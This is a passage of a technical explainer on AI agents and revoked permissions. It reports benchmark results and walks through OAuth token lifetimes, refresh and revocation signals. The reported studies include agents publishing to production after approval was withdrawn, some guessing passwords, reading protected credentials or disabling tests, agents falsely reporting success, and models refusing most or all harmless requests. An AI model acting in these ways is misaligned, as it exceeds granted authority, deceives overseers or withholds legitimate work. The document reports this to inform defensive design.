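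Most of the models also refused a lot of valid work. Gemma and Sonnet rejected more than half of the harmless cases, and GPT rejected all of them, giving the need for another check as the reason. Another check would be reasonable, but the study didn't allow one. Fable separated the two kinds of case best, though again only on the runs its provider allowed. The label "safe_commit" may also have influenced the answers, since it might make a model less likely to label anything safe.

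A test that counted only unauthorized writes would rank GPT near the top here, even though in this setup it would never have completed a legitimate task. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing its cases. The agent gets the same request in two versions of a company's systems, which differ only in a record that determines whether the request is authorized. It passes only if it does the work in the authorized version and no harm in the other. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of 100 pairs. It explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of the authorized requests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so with 42.8%. Unlike GPT in the controlled study, these models were free to look things up, but many stopped before they reached the record that showed whether the request was authorized.

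If Dana's agent stops paying invoices whenever it is uncertain, the company's suppliers go unpaid, and someone will eventually tell the agent to stop asking.

### What agents do after a refusal

Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks used OpenHands, an open platform for software agents. The agent had to repair a fault in a program and publish the repair to production, the live version of the system. Each task had tests that failed on the original code and passed with a correct repair. The instructions included a command for checking the status of the approval and a rule that, if the agent lost approval for production, it should publish to staging, a separate copy for trying things out. Staging had its own approval, which didn't cover production.

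GPT, Sonnet and Fable ran 48 of these tasks between them. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, they published to production in all 12 runs where the owner had withdrawn approval. All 12 repairs passed the tests, and a reviewer who looked at the code would have found nothing wrong. In four of these runs the agent later published to staging as well, which did not undo the production release.

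When the service did check the approval, it refused all such attempts, and the agents then behaved well. In 12 runs where nobody had announced the withdrawal, they published to staging in 11 and stopped in one. None of them had run the status command before first trying to publish. GPT had apparently used a status tool well in the other study, but here it tried to publish first and adjusted when the service refused. Whether a model checks in one kind of work is a poor guide to whether it will check in another.

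The Qwen and Gemma runs provide little evidence about whether agents respect a withdrawal, because most ended before the agent got as far as publishing. The agents published in only 2 of the 32 runs, and 22 runs ended because the agent reached its execution limit.

In a further study, the models chose their own tools for changing support tickets, and a service checked each write. Of 131 attempted writes, the service applied the 62 that had a current approval for exactly that change and refused the other 69. When a write was refused but there was still an authorized way to proceed, Qwen sent the same write again, and it finished three of its five cases. The other four models each read the ticket before trying again in five of their six cases, and finished four or five.

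All five models also made the same mistake with grouped writes. They sent two changes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. In all five cases, LangChain on its own carried out the second change, while the checking service refused it. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket and got a new approval. Fable sent the change again and got a new approval, Sonnet stopped after reading, and Qwen grouped its changes again and never completed the second. An agent that submits ten of Dana's invoices in one message has a similar weakness, because the model chooses the tenth payment before it can see what happened to the first.

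The agents in the OpenHands tasks had other options after a refusal. Agents often respond badly when only a person can help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles such as read-only files in the way of coding agents and marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence to know it was stuck. In the cases that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs reached that step, but about a third continued until they reached the 80-step limit. A few agents guessed passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

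Giving the agent a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and undesired requests from 3.89% to 0.68%. The resulting reports nearly always identified the obstacle, but 35.7% of them only partly described what the agent had done and verified. That would be a serious omission for a colleague taking over Dana's invoices, who most needs to know which ones the agent has already paid.

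### A changed role

Santos-Grueiro's studies did not test what happens when the user changes jobs. In them, the owner withdrew approval for a particular action or changed a fact on which the approval depended. A notice that Dana has moved to another department is less specific. The model has to infer that she can no longer approve payments, that her old purchase orders are probably off limits, and that she may still read the staff handbook. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to make this kind of inference, in which one change in a user's situation should invalidate other things they remember about that user. The low counts in the notice column are therefore a best case for Dana, unless the harness states which permissions she has lost.

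The silent column is closer to what usually happens after a transfer. Dana's agent may be worse off than the agents in the study, because its prompt identifies her as a finance manager and may not include a rule for what to do if that stops being true. The agent also runs for two days, while the study allowed 16 model calls. It is not known whether a notice still works several hundred steps after it arrives, and it may not, because summaries tend to drop prohibitions.

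A lookup tool is more likely to help if the instructions specify what to look up. Zhao and Lin added a checklist of about sixty words to the request. It named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether they were met. On 12 tasks where the agent had to check something before opening a protected record, success rates rose from 31–86%, depending on the model, to 97–100%. The suite was small, and across all 24 tasks only one of the four models' gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Authorization also stayed the same throughout each run, so a single check was enough. Dana's agent would have to look up her role again before each payment or batch, and somebody would have to know in advance that her role needed checking.

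Reading a record can be a violation. After a refusal, most of the models in the ticket study first reread the record, which was sensible because they were still allowed to read it. But Dana has lost the right to see supplier accounts as well as the right to pay. Zhao and Lin found that 78.3% of the violations on their 100 tasks were reads of protected records before the agent had checked whether it was allowed to open them. In 35.7% of the unauthorized cases, such reads were Claude Sonnet 5.5's only violations, while it carried out a forbidden write or disclosure in only 1.9%. If the payment service refuses Dana's agent at 11:23 and the agent then opens the supplier's file to find out why, the document store needs to refuse it too.

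## Whether a model can keep its own record of who is allowed to do what

If the harness tells Dana's agent about every grant and revocation that affects its job, the agent could keep a running list of who may do what instead of querying another system before each payment. ResidualAuth, a theoretical framework and benchmark from September 2026, addresses how much such a record must contain and how well models keep one. A list of current permissions is not enough, even if every entry is correct.

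### Two histories with the same permissions

In ResidualAuth's central example, an administrator lets Agent 1 export some data and pass that permission on, and Agent 1 passes it to Agent 2. Agent 2 then receives the same permission a second time, from the administrator in one history and from Agent 1 again in the other. In both histories, both agents can export the data today.

Then the administrator revokes Agent 1's permission. In the first history, Agent 2 can still export because it has a grant directly from the administrator. In the second, it can't, because both its grants came from Agent 1, which no longer has the permission.

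Ordinary databases work on the same principle. In PostgreSQL, a widely used one, if users A and B have both given C the same privilege, A can withdraw only A's own grant, and C keeps the privilege through B. A can also order a cascade. According to the manual's *REVOKE* page, this removes only passed-on privileges that trace back to the user who is losing theirs, so anyone who also has the privilege from somebody else keeps it.

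In Dana's company, the finance director is the administrator, Dana is Agent 1 and her invoice agent is Agent 2. After Dana's transfer, the agent may keep paying invoices only if the director had also authorized it separately. The sentence "the agent may pay invoices" was true on Monday morning either way, so it can't be used to decide whether the agent may still pay them at 11:22.

### Eight histories for three people and agents

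In the framework, the grants for one permission form a graph. Each person or agent is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. One point is the owner, who always has the permission. Anyone else has it if a path of arrows leads from the owner to them. Revoking a grant removes its arrow. Under the cascading rule, it also removes every arrow whose giver has lost the permission as a result.

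Two histories are equivalent if every possible future sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. A program that is never wrong about permissions must distinguish any two histories that are not equivalent. Otherwise, it would give some future request the same answer after both histories when the right answers differ. This is a standard result about automata, applied here to permissions.

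By the main theorem, if there are N people and agents besides the owner, at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) histories can agree completely on who can reach whom along the arrows without any two of them being equivalent.

With N = 3, the count is small enough to do by hand. Let the owner be the finance director, and let the other three be Dana, her invoice agent and the second agent, which chases missing purchase orders. The permission is to read supplier accounts. The director grants it to Dana, Dana to the invoice agent, and the invoice agent to the second agent. This chain already gives all three access, but three more grants could exist that skip a link:

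- from the director to the invoice agent
- from the director to the second agent
- from Dana to the second agent

Each of these three events may or may not have happened, so there are eight possible histories. A list of who has access is the same in all eight, and so is a full table of who can reach whom.

Now the director revokes Dana's permission. In four of the eight histories, the director had also authorized the invoice agent, so both agents keep their access. In two, the director had authorized only the second agent, so it keeps its access and the invoice agent loses its own. In the remaining two, both agents lose access. The third shortcut doesn't affect the result of this revocation, but it can affect others. If Dana stays in finance and withdraws the invoice agent's permission, and the director authorized neither agent, the second agent keeps its access only if Dana authorized it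 directly.

The general proof works the same way. For any shortcut, one can revoke every other grant to its receiver and check whether the receiver still has access. So for each possible shortcut, some future decision depends on whether it exists. Ten people and agents have 45 possible shortcuts, which gives about 35 trillion histories with identical current permissions.

### What the record has to hold

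If nobody could revoke permissions, a list of current permissions would be enough, because grants would only add access. The list would need one yes-or-no entry for each person or agent, so it would grow in proportion to their number, N. Once revocation is possible, the record has to show who has granted access to whom, and it grows with the square of N. For three people and agents, a perfect monitor needs to distinguish 8 situations without revocation and 332 with cascading revocation. For a hundred, it needs 100 bits without revocation and about 10,000 with it.

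But 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte. The bounds apply to a monitor that is never wrong about any possible future, and they don't imply that a model's context is too short. A summary such as "user is an admin" keeps the conclusion but drops the grants behind it. If someone later revokes one of those grants, it's impossible to tell from the summary whether the user is still an admin. The missing grants might have fitted in a sentence or two, but a summarizer removes them because they look redundant at the time.

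Recording the path through which each person currently has access isn't always enough either. Suppose the director has directly authorized both Dana and a colleague. Both then lose those grants, and the colleague tries to authorize Dana again. The colleague can do so only if a third person had also authorized the colleague, and a record of Dana's own path wouldn't include that grant.

A further theorem gives a minimum error rate for answers based on an incomplete summary. Suppose that the relevant grants are random and that the next question is equally likely to depend on any of them. A summary that keeps half the information about them leads to at least 11% wrong answers, and one that keeps none leads to 50%. More reasoning can't lower this minimum, because the model still has only the incomplete summary, but going back to the full history or querying another system can. Real grants are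 less random, and a model could often guess correctly that people got their access from their manager, so these percentages are a poor forecast for an actual company.

A company can reduce what it has to remember by allowing each person only one source for a permission. That leaves 29 possible situations in the three-person case instead of 332. But nobody then has a backup source, so Agent 2 would lose its access whenever its one grantor did, even if the administrator would have been willing to authorize it.

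The graph is also simpler than most companies' rules. In it, anyone who may use a permission may also pass it on, and there are no groups, explicit prohibitions or permissions that cover several kinds of resource. More realistic rules would change the exact counts, but the two-agent example would still hold.

### Asking for the answer

For the benchmark, the researchers turned such histories into pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair have the same people, current permissions, later revocation and final request, but opposite right answers. In one pair, the grants take up the first three lines. After 27 lines reporting no change, the administrator revokes a grant and an agent asks to post a message. A model gets credit only if it is right in both episodes, so one that always refuses scores zero. Random guessing would score 25%.

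Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4, all open-weight models, each attempted 16 pairs. When they had only a 256-token extract of the events, the first three got no pairs right and Mistral Small 4 got two. When a tool also gave them a trusted, current decision on the request, the first three got all 16 right and Mistral Small 4 got 15. With a placebo tool, which returned answers in the same format without consulting the record, none of the models got any pairs right, so the improvement came from the tool's information rather than from having a tool to call.

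Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but it is enough to establish a gap this wide. The two conditions were also far from equal, because the tool supplied the answer and the models only had to follow it. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves. It also doesn't show how often a summary would mislead an agent in ordinary work, because every pair depended on a detail about who granted what. In a separate set of more realistic workflows, with 24 pairs per model, Qwen got 15 right from summaries and 19 from the full record of events, Gemma got 16 and 19, and Mistral Small got 1 and 22.

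The researchers also tested GPT-5.6, the only proprietary model in the study, on 32 pairs without giving it any decisions. With the full history it got 30 right, and both errors were refusals of permitted requests. With the extract it got none right, which was almost inevitable because the two episodes in each pair had produced identical extracts.

A capable model can work out permissions from a complete history, at least when it can reason before answering. In another test, the four open-weight models read every event as an ordinary message and had to answer immediately, and none got more than 3 of 128 pairs right. Gemma also produced many answers in an invalid format. When the models received the history in a compact notation and could write out an analysis first, Qwen and Gemma got 32 of 32, Ministral 30 and Mistral Small 10. The two tests used different cases, so the difference isn't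 all due to the analysis. Still, a harness that puts every grant into the context and asks for an immediate yes or no uses the arrangement that did worst.

### Notes that models keep for themselves

A two-day job outgrows the context, so the agent has to work from notes. In the benchmark's simplest test, the grants that decided the answer stayed in place while the model took notes. When notes were limited to 128 tokens, no model's notes were adequate for any of the 32 pairs. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, three models' notes were adequate for all 32, and Mistral Small's were adequate for 17.

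In the harder test, some grants were removed by a direct revocation, a cascade or an expiry date, and the model had to update its notes to match. Qwen and Gemma each read 64 events, eight at a time, and after each batch rewrote their notes from only the previous version and the new events. At the end, each model was told of one more revocation and had to decide on a request. For comparison, each model also answered from the full history and from an exact record of the grants. The table gives correct pairs out of 32.

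| Model and type of change | Own notes | Full history | Exact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, revocation | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen, cascade | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen, expiry | 14 | 31 | 32 |
| Gemma, revocation | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemma, cascade | 18 | 28 | 31 |
| Gemma, expiry | 15 | 31 | 29 |

Gemma did no worse with its own notes when grants ended by direct revocation. In the other cases, both models did worse with theirs. Lack of space doesn't explain this, because the notes could hold 1,024 tokens and the longest exact record took 833.

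To find out what went wrong, the researchers had a program read each set of final notes and apply four test revocations to it. Qwen's failures came mostly from how it kept the notes. In 17 of the 32 revocation pairs and 19 of the expiry pairs, its notes were readable but failed at least one test. When its notes passed, it answered correctly in 33 of 34 pairs.

Gemma's expiry notes passed in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The notes still listed expired grants, but with the right end dates, so a careful reader could have disregarded those grants. This resembles the earlier finding that some models detect that a date has passed but still give outdated advice.

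Gemma's cascade notes failed in another way. The program rejected them in all 32 pairs, typically because Gemma had kept a grant but dropped the one it depended on. When the program skipped the faulty entries and used the rest, it passed all four tests in 31 pairs, compared with 18 for Gemma itself. For this kind of record, a developer might do better to have the model write down the grants and ordinary software work out the answer, though a test of two models on artificial cases is weak evidence for a design.

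An earlier, stricter version of the test required notes to contain only what was still in force. The four open-weight models together passed one of its 128 pairs. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a single harmless expired entry or formatting error was enough to fail a pair.

### What counts as an authoritative source

These results favour checking a system that keeps the grants over relying on the model's memory of them, but this helps only if the model does the check. In one run with extended reasoning on, Qwen used the decision tool in 24 of 64 episodes and was right every time. In the other 40 it answered from the extract, and its overall score fell to 12 of 32 pairs, compared with 32 of 32 with reasoning off. In a later version with a separate step for choosing whether to look up the decision, Qwen did so in 58 of 64 episodes and got 29 pairs right. It got all 32 when the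 harness supplied the decision every time. The three-pair difference could be chance, but it takes little extra work for the harness to fetch the decision itself, so there's no good reason to leave the choice to the model.

A stored memory is a poor substitute for that system, even if it includes the revocation. Many memory systems for agents mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, and tested nine models across nine scenarios. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement in the search results and led agents to the unsafe action. Shen and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agent and its memory and withholds revoked records.

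ResidualAuth also found that searching past events worked poorly. When Qwen received the events whose wording best matched the request, it approved every request and got none of 128 pairs right. When it received the most recent events instead, it got 52 right. A search for text about Dana and payments will easily find the grant, but it may miss a later revocation that uses different words.

Moving permission decisions out of the model also requires another system to keep the full record of grants, and not all systems do. Before version 16, PostgreSQL didn't track which role memberships depended on which others, so a cascading revocation left the dependent memberships in place. If Dana had added colleagues to a finance role in such a database, they would have stayed in it after she lost her own membership.

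Even if the agent looks up a permission, the permission can change before the agent uses it. The security principle of complete mediation, which dates from the 1970s, holds that a system should check every access and be cautious about relying on remembered results of earlier checks. If the agent has handed work to another service, that service needs to check permissions too.

The service that carries out the action should therefore also check permissions, whatever the model has looked up. The researchers ran Qwen through 128 episodes in which the service carried out every request, and another 128 in which it refused unauthorized ones. Qwen made eight unauthorized attempts in each run, and all eight succeeded in the first run and none in the second. Its judgement was no better with the check in place, and it got no pairs right in either run. A service's check can block a payment that Dana's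 agent shouldn't make, but it doesn't help when the agent skips a permitted payment because it wrongly classifies it as unauthorized.

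## Short-lived access tokens in a run of many hours

A payment service can refuse Dana's agent only if something the service checks reflects her transfer. Under OAuth, the service checks the agent's access token, so how soon the payments stop depends on how the service checks the token and on what the authorization server looked up before issuing it.

### Checking a token locally or looking it up

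A self-contained access token is one that the payment service can verify without contacting the authorization server. It includes the user's identity and permissions, an expiry time and a signature. The other common design is a reference token, a random string that means nothing by itself. Each time the service receives one, it queries the authorization server to find out whether the token is still active and what it permits, a step called introspection.

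A service that checks access tokens locally can keep doing so when the authorization server is down, but it can't detect a revocation. With reference tokens, the authorization server takes part in every check, so revocation can take effect immediately. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes short-lived tokens as another option. The service still checks them locally, but the client has to return to the authorization server often for a new token, which the server can refuse to issue.

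Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, allows a busy service to cache the authorization server's responses to avoid a network call for every request, but warns that the service may then accept a revoked token. Richer lets the system's designers decide how long to cache responses and notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off.

Even a fresh introspection response may contain an old role. *Claims Lifecycle*, in Duende Software's documentation for its authorization server IdentityServer, explains that introspection retrieves the stored record of the token and checks that the user's account is active. Unless something has updated that record, the role in it dates from when the server issued the token. At 11:23 the response would therefore list the token as active and Dana as a finance manager. Deleting the token from the server's database would stop the payments at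 once, but someone has to know to delete it or have set up a program to do so.

### How long an old token keeps working

Suppose the company uses self-contained tokens that last 60 minutes, and the harness gets one at 09:00, 10:00 and 11:00. The 11:00 token works until 12:00, 38 minutes after the transfer. If the agent pays an invoice every two minutes, it makes about 19 payments in that time. With five-minute tokens, the harness would have got its latest token at 11:20, and that token would work for three minutes after the transfer, enough for one or two payments.

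In the worst case, the transfer happens just after the server issues a token, and the staleness window is the token's full lifetime. If the transfer is equally likely at any moment, the window averages half the lifetime, which is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and 2.5 minutes for a 5-minute token.

Caches can lengthen the window. Say the payment service remembers for ten minutes that a request from Dana's agent passed its checks. A check at 11:59 then lets payments through until 12:09. In general, the window is at most the remaining life of the token plus the life of the cache, here 48 minutes. (For stored introspection responses, Richer's standard prevents the two from adding up. If a response includes the token's expiry time, the service may not use it after that.)

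A cache behind the authorization server is worse because it affects new tokens too. If the server reads roles from a copy of the staff directory that can be 30 minutes old, it may issue tokens with Dana's old role until 11:52. The last of these would expire at 12:52 if tokens last an hour and at 11:57 if they last five minutes. Shortening the token lifetime cuts the worst case from 90 minutes to 35, and 30 of those 35 minutes come from the directory copy.

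An agent that runs for eight hours needs 8 tokens if each lasts an hour and 96 if each lasts five minutes. The difference hardly matters for one agent, but a thousand agents with five-minute tokens would send the authorization server 12,000 requests an hour instead of 1,000. If the server went down for ten minutes, all of those agents would have to stop. Introspection without a cache can put even more load on the server, since an agent that makes 2,000 requests in a day causes 2,000 lookups.

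*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which standardizes how clients present tokens, recommends lifetimes of an hour or less. Duende Software recommends 5 to 15 minutes for self-contained tokens. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* sets a one-hour lifetime for staff systems because the ministry couldn't cut off someone using a stolen eight-hour token until it expired. Microsoft gives each token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes to spread out renewals, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*. Dana's 11:00 token might then last until 12:30, so a harness should read the expiry time that comes with each token instead of assuming an hour.

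Harnesses often renew tokens early to avoid failures in the middle of a task. The blog post *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends renewing after 70–80% of the lifetime. At 75%, the harness would replace the 11:00 token at 11:45, so the agent could lose its payment permission 15 minutes sooner. But the old token still works until noon, so the harness should discard it if the server refuses the renewal.

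### What a renewal checks

These figures assume that the authorization server reads Dana's current role before it issues each new token. If it copies the role from the old token instead, the harness gets a new token with the same outdated role every five minutes, and Dana's old authority lasts as long as the refresh token is valid.

In the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, Watson (2026) explains that refresh tokens only provide new access tokens within an existing authorization, and neither grant nor renew authorization. In practice, servers differ in how they establish that the authorization still exists.

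When IdentityServer renews a token, by default it checks only that the user's account is active and copies everything else from the original sign-in. Closing Dana's account would stop the next renewal, but transferring her would not change the renewed token. A setting that is off by default makes the server read her current details at each renewal, which takes an extra query.

The problem is harder when one company's service relies on another company's sign-in system. In *When using an enterprise IdP, when are changes on the IdP side*, a thread on the forum of the sign-in provider Auth0, ggulyas asked whether a role that a customer revokes would disappear at the next token renewal. The reply was that it wouldn't, and neither would a deleted user, because Auth0 uses the data from the last sign-in and doesn't contact the customer's system again. The suggested remedy was for the customer's system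 to send Auth0 a request to end the user's sessions, which also invalidates the refresh tokens. ggulyas objected that this would require work from every customer.

Other systems recheck the user's access when a token is renewed. According to Microsoft, its Entra sign-in service re-evaluates authorization policies at each renewal and issues new tokens only if the user is still authorized. This would stop Dana's payments only if one of the policies refers to her role or department. AWS and Ory let the company supply the check. AWS's *Pre token generation Lambda trigger* describes a function that runs at renewal and can change the user's groups, and Ory's *Updating claims at token refresh* describes a call to a web address the company chooses. If Ory's call fails, the renewal fails too, which is the right behaviour for an agent that makes payments.

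Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, also updates roles at renewal. According to a subject line on the keycloak-dev mailing list, the new token may contain additional roles. If Dana's new job lets her approve travel, the invoice agent could acquire that right at 12:00 without anyone deciding that it should. Limiting the agent's tokens to the services it needs is good practice anyway and would prevent most of this.

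A server may not even check whether an account is still enabled before it issues a token. OSV's *CVE-2025-14559* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, records that Keycloak could issue access and refresh tokens for disabled users when a privileged client exchanged one token for another. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1609* describes a similar flaw in a preview feature of one version. A company can test for such problems by changing the role on a test account, renewing its token and trying a payment, then repeating the test with the account disabled.

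tianpan.co recommends making every renewal depend on whether the user is still authorized. Its example is a user who starts an agent at 9:00 and leaves the company at 9:30, while the agent is still working at 9:45. The post would pause the job if the user had left, changed their credentials or withdrawn the grant. Dana has done none of these, so a company that copied the list would have to add a change of role.

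Without a check of this kind, the refresh token is likely to outlast the job. According to Microsoft, an Entra refresh token lasts by default until someone revokes it or it goes unused for 90 days. Companies can no longer shorten these periods directly, but they can make users sign in again at set intervals. If Dana had to sign in every eight hours, the agent could keep using her old role for no more than a working day, but it would also stop every night when it ran unattended.

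Watson's draft would at least give the client advance notice of when an authorization ends. With each new refresh token, the server would report how long the client may hold it unused and how long the user's authorization has left. In the draft's example, a user allows access for ten days and the server requires a renewal at least every seven. On day 0 the two values are seven and ten days, on day 2 they are seven and eight, and on day 7 both are three. If Dana's authority to pay were due to end on Tuesday at noon, the server would report on Monday at 09:00 that the harness had 27 hours left for a two-day job. The same could work for a transfer scheduled by the personnel department, but not for a sudden one.

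The company could also revoke the refresh token at 11:22. However, the procedure standardized by Lodderstedt and colleagues is for clients, and the server first checks that the token belongs to the client making the request. The personnel system would need another route, such as *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft that would let outside systems ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. Revoking the refresh token also doesn't always stop the access token. Under the standard, servers should invalidate both, but they don't have to support revoking access tokens, and a service that checks tokens locally would still accept the access token. The 11:00 token may therefore work until 12:00.

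### Two calls renewing the same token

Short-lived access tokens must be renewed more often, and each renewal can go wrong. Suppose that at 10:00, well before the transfer, Dana's agent looks up ten purchase orders in parallel just as its access token expires. All ten requests fail, and the code handling each request tries to get a new access token with the same refresh token.

Many servers rotate refresh tokens, issuing a new one with each renewal and invalidating the old one. The first call succeeds, but the second presents the refresh token that the first call's renewal invalidated, and the server can't tell whether this is an accident or theft. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, says the server should then revoke the active refresh token too, so the client needs a new sign-in. The invoice job therefore stops at 10:00, even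 though Dana is still a finance manager.

ClawKit, a help site, attributes one error in the OpenClaw agent to several agents renewing the same OpenAI token at once. An April 2026 patch on sigkill.computer describes a related problem in the oh-my-pi project. When one copy of the program renewed a shared token first, the other copies could permanently disable the credential because they treated their own failed renewals as a withdrawal of access.

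If the harness runs as one process, a lock is enough. One call renews the token while the others wait, and then they all use the new one. If the harness runs on several machines, the lock has to cover all of them, and each call must reread the stored token after it gets the lock. Without the reread, as tianpan.co points out, the calls try to renew the same old token one after another.

WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) recommends a conditional write rather than a shared lock, so that the program saves its new token only if the stored one hasn't changed since the program read it. This still works if a lock expires while its holder waits for a slow reply, but it doesn't stop two calls from contacting the server at once. In *Session resilience*, WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, also describes a grace period for replayed refresh tokens, so a second call made at nearly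 the same time need not end the session.

Duende Software (2024) made refresh tokens reusable by default because rotation caused problems so often. Reusing tokens removes one way to detect theft, but the IETF requires rotation only for clients that can't keep a secret. Even for those clients, it accepts tokens bound to one copy of the client instead. A harness on a company's own server can usually keep a secret, so reusable refresh tokens are a reasonable choice for Dana's agent, as long as the authorization server rereads her role at each renewal.

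### Errors that don't give the reason

When a service rejects a token, the harness often can't tell whether the token expired or someone withdrew Dana's access. Jones and Hardt define one error, `invalid_token`, for expired, revoked or malformed access tokens. A failed renewal produces `invalid_grant`, which also covers expiry and revocation, and Watson's draft doesn't change that. Richer advises authorization servers not to tell a service why a token is inactive, so that they don't reveal too much about their internal state.

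The model may not see an error. Scalekit, which sells authentication software for agents, warns that a tool whose token has expired may return an empty result, which the model interprets as "no data". Dana's agent could conclude that an invoice has no purchase order when the search never ran. tianpan.co describes agents that react to a failed write by trying something else, or that decide the task is complete enough and report success.

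CLI Agent Spec's *Credential Expiry Mid-Session*, part of a set of guidelines for command-line tools, proposes that tools report expired credentials as a separate error that includes the expiry time and the renewal command. If a tool doesn't make this distinction, the guideline recommends that the agent treat every such failure as final to avoid endless retries. It also warns that an agent may try to undo its work and fail because it is using the same expired credential.

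Never retrying is sensible for a model that has only a command's output, but too strict for a harness that holds the refresh token and can try a renewal. The harness can also compare the time of the rejection with the token's expiry time. If the token should last until noon, a rejection at 12:01 is probably routine, but one at 11:23 suggests that someone has revoked it.

*The Concurrent OAuth Refresh Guide* lists several reasons a renewal can fail with `invalid_grant`, including a lost race, a program that failed to save its latest refresh token, and a user who revoked access or changed their password. The harness can identify most lost races by comparing the refresh token it sent with the one now in storage.

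| What the harness receives | Likely cause | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_token` from a service | The access token expired or someone revoked it | Renew once and retry once |
| `insufficient_scope` from a service | The token is valid but doesn't cover this action | Stop that kind of action and ask a person |
| `invalid_grant`, with a newer token in storage | Another call renewed first | Use the newer token |
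| `invalid_grant`, with nothing newer in storage | Someone revoked access, the refresh token expired, or the server detected reuse | Pause the job and ask for a new sign-in |
| No reply from the authorization server | A temporary fault | Wait and try again, up to a limit |

The limit of one renewal and one retry comes from tianpan.co, which warns that anything more can overload the authorization server and hide real failures. The harness should do all this itself and tell the model the outcome plainly, for example that the payment service refused access and the job is paused. If Dana signs in again after the pause, the new tokens should reflect her new role, so someone in finance still needs to take over the invoices.

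An older version of Keycloak returned a more informative error. Red Hat's *Error refreshing a token because of modified roles* describes how the server refuses to renew a token and names the role that the user has lost. Dana's harness could then identify exactly what had changed, but it would also lose access to everything that she is still allowed to do. A developer on the keycloak-dev mailing list argued that the server should instead renew the token without that role. This would suit Dana better, but OAuth treats a token's contents as opaque to the client, so the harness may not detect the change until the payment service refuses the next invoice.

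### The agent's own credential

An agent can also have a short-lived credential of its own. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, replaces fixed passwords with certificates or tokens that expire quickly. Software running alongside the agent checks which program is asking for a credential and replaces the credential before it expires. This way, Dana's invoice agent could identify itself for two days without anyone signing in, and a stolen credential would soon stop working.

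Each renewal confirms that the program is still the invoice agent, so renewals still succeed after 11:22, but they provide no evidence about Dana's job. According to the IETF, an access token's subject should be the user if a user took part in granting access, and the client program otherwise. If the agent uses its SPIFFE credential to get a token in its own name, the subject is the agent, and the payment service has no user whose role it could check. The IETF also warns that a service may confuse users with client programs. A malicious program that can choose its own identifier might choose one that belongs to a person and gain access to that person's data.

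The payment service therefore needs tokens for Dana's invoices that name both the agent and the user, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The staleness window for her permission depends only on the information about the user. If the agent's credential lasts five minutes but Dana's token lasts 60, payments can continue until 12:00.

An authorization server can use the agent's credential to bind a refresh token to one copy of the client, so a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere. The company can also stop the agent by refusing to renew its credential. If all the agent's sessions share one identity, this stops everybody's work, so to stop only one user's job, the company needs to give each session its own identity.

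## Revocation notices sent between services

A payment service that relies on access tokens detects Dana's transfer only when the agent's token expires or when the service looks something up. The company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to all the others, could notify the payment service as soon as her role changes. According to the OpenID Foundation (2025), standards for such notices became final on 2 September 2025. It explained that sign-ins often last for days or weeks, and that services relying on another system for sign-in had no standard way to receive security updates in between. Apple, IBM and Okta were early adopters.

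The Shared Signals Framework covers how services send events to one another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sign-in sessions, and a third standard, RISC, covers changes to accounts, such as when one is disabled. A sign-in session is the time during which a service treats someone as signed in, so it may start or end at a different time from a run of Dana's agent.

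### From a change of role to a signed event

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the service that sends events the transmitter and the service that gets them the receiver. The receiver first sets up a stream by listing the types of event it requests. The transmitter replies with the types it will send, which may be fewer. With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event straight to the receiver. With polling, the receiver collects events, so an event may wait until the next poll.

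Suppose Dana's company has set up a stream from its identity provider to its payment service. At 11:22, four things should happen:

1. The personnel system records the transfer, and the identity provider changes Dana's role.
2. The identity provider creates an event, signs it and sends it down the stream.
3. The payment service checks the signature against the identity provider's published key, and checks that the sender and recipient are the right ones for this stream.
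4. The payment service finds the sign-in sessions and tokens that the event concerns, and ends them or narrows what they allow.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event. The best fit for Dana's transfer is `token-claims-change`, which reports that a fact stated in a token is no longer the same. With invented values, the main fields would look like this:

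| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's identity provider | Who sent the event |
| `aud` | The payment service | Who should receive it |
| `iat` | Monday, 11:22:04 | When the sender created it |
| `txn` | transfer-90217 | A label shared by all events with the same cause |
| `sub_id` | Dana's email address | Whom it concerns |
| `event_timestamp` | Monday, 11:22:00 | When the role changed |
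| `claims` | role: travel-approver | The new value |

The `event_timestamp` field is optional but worth including. If the event takes three minutes to arrive, the payment service can use the timestamp to find payments it accepted after the transfer, for someone to review. The event contains only the new role, so the payment service must already have a rule for what a travel approver may do.

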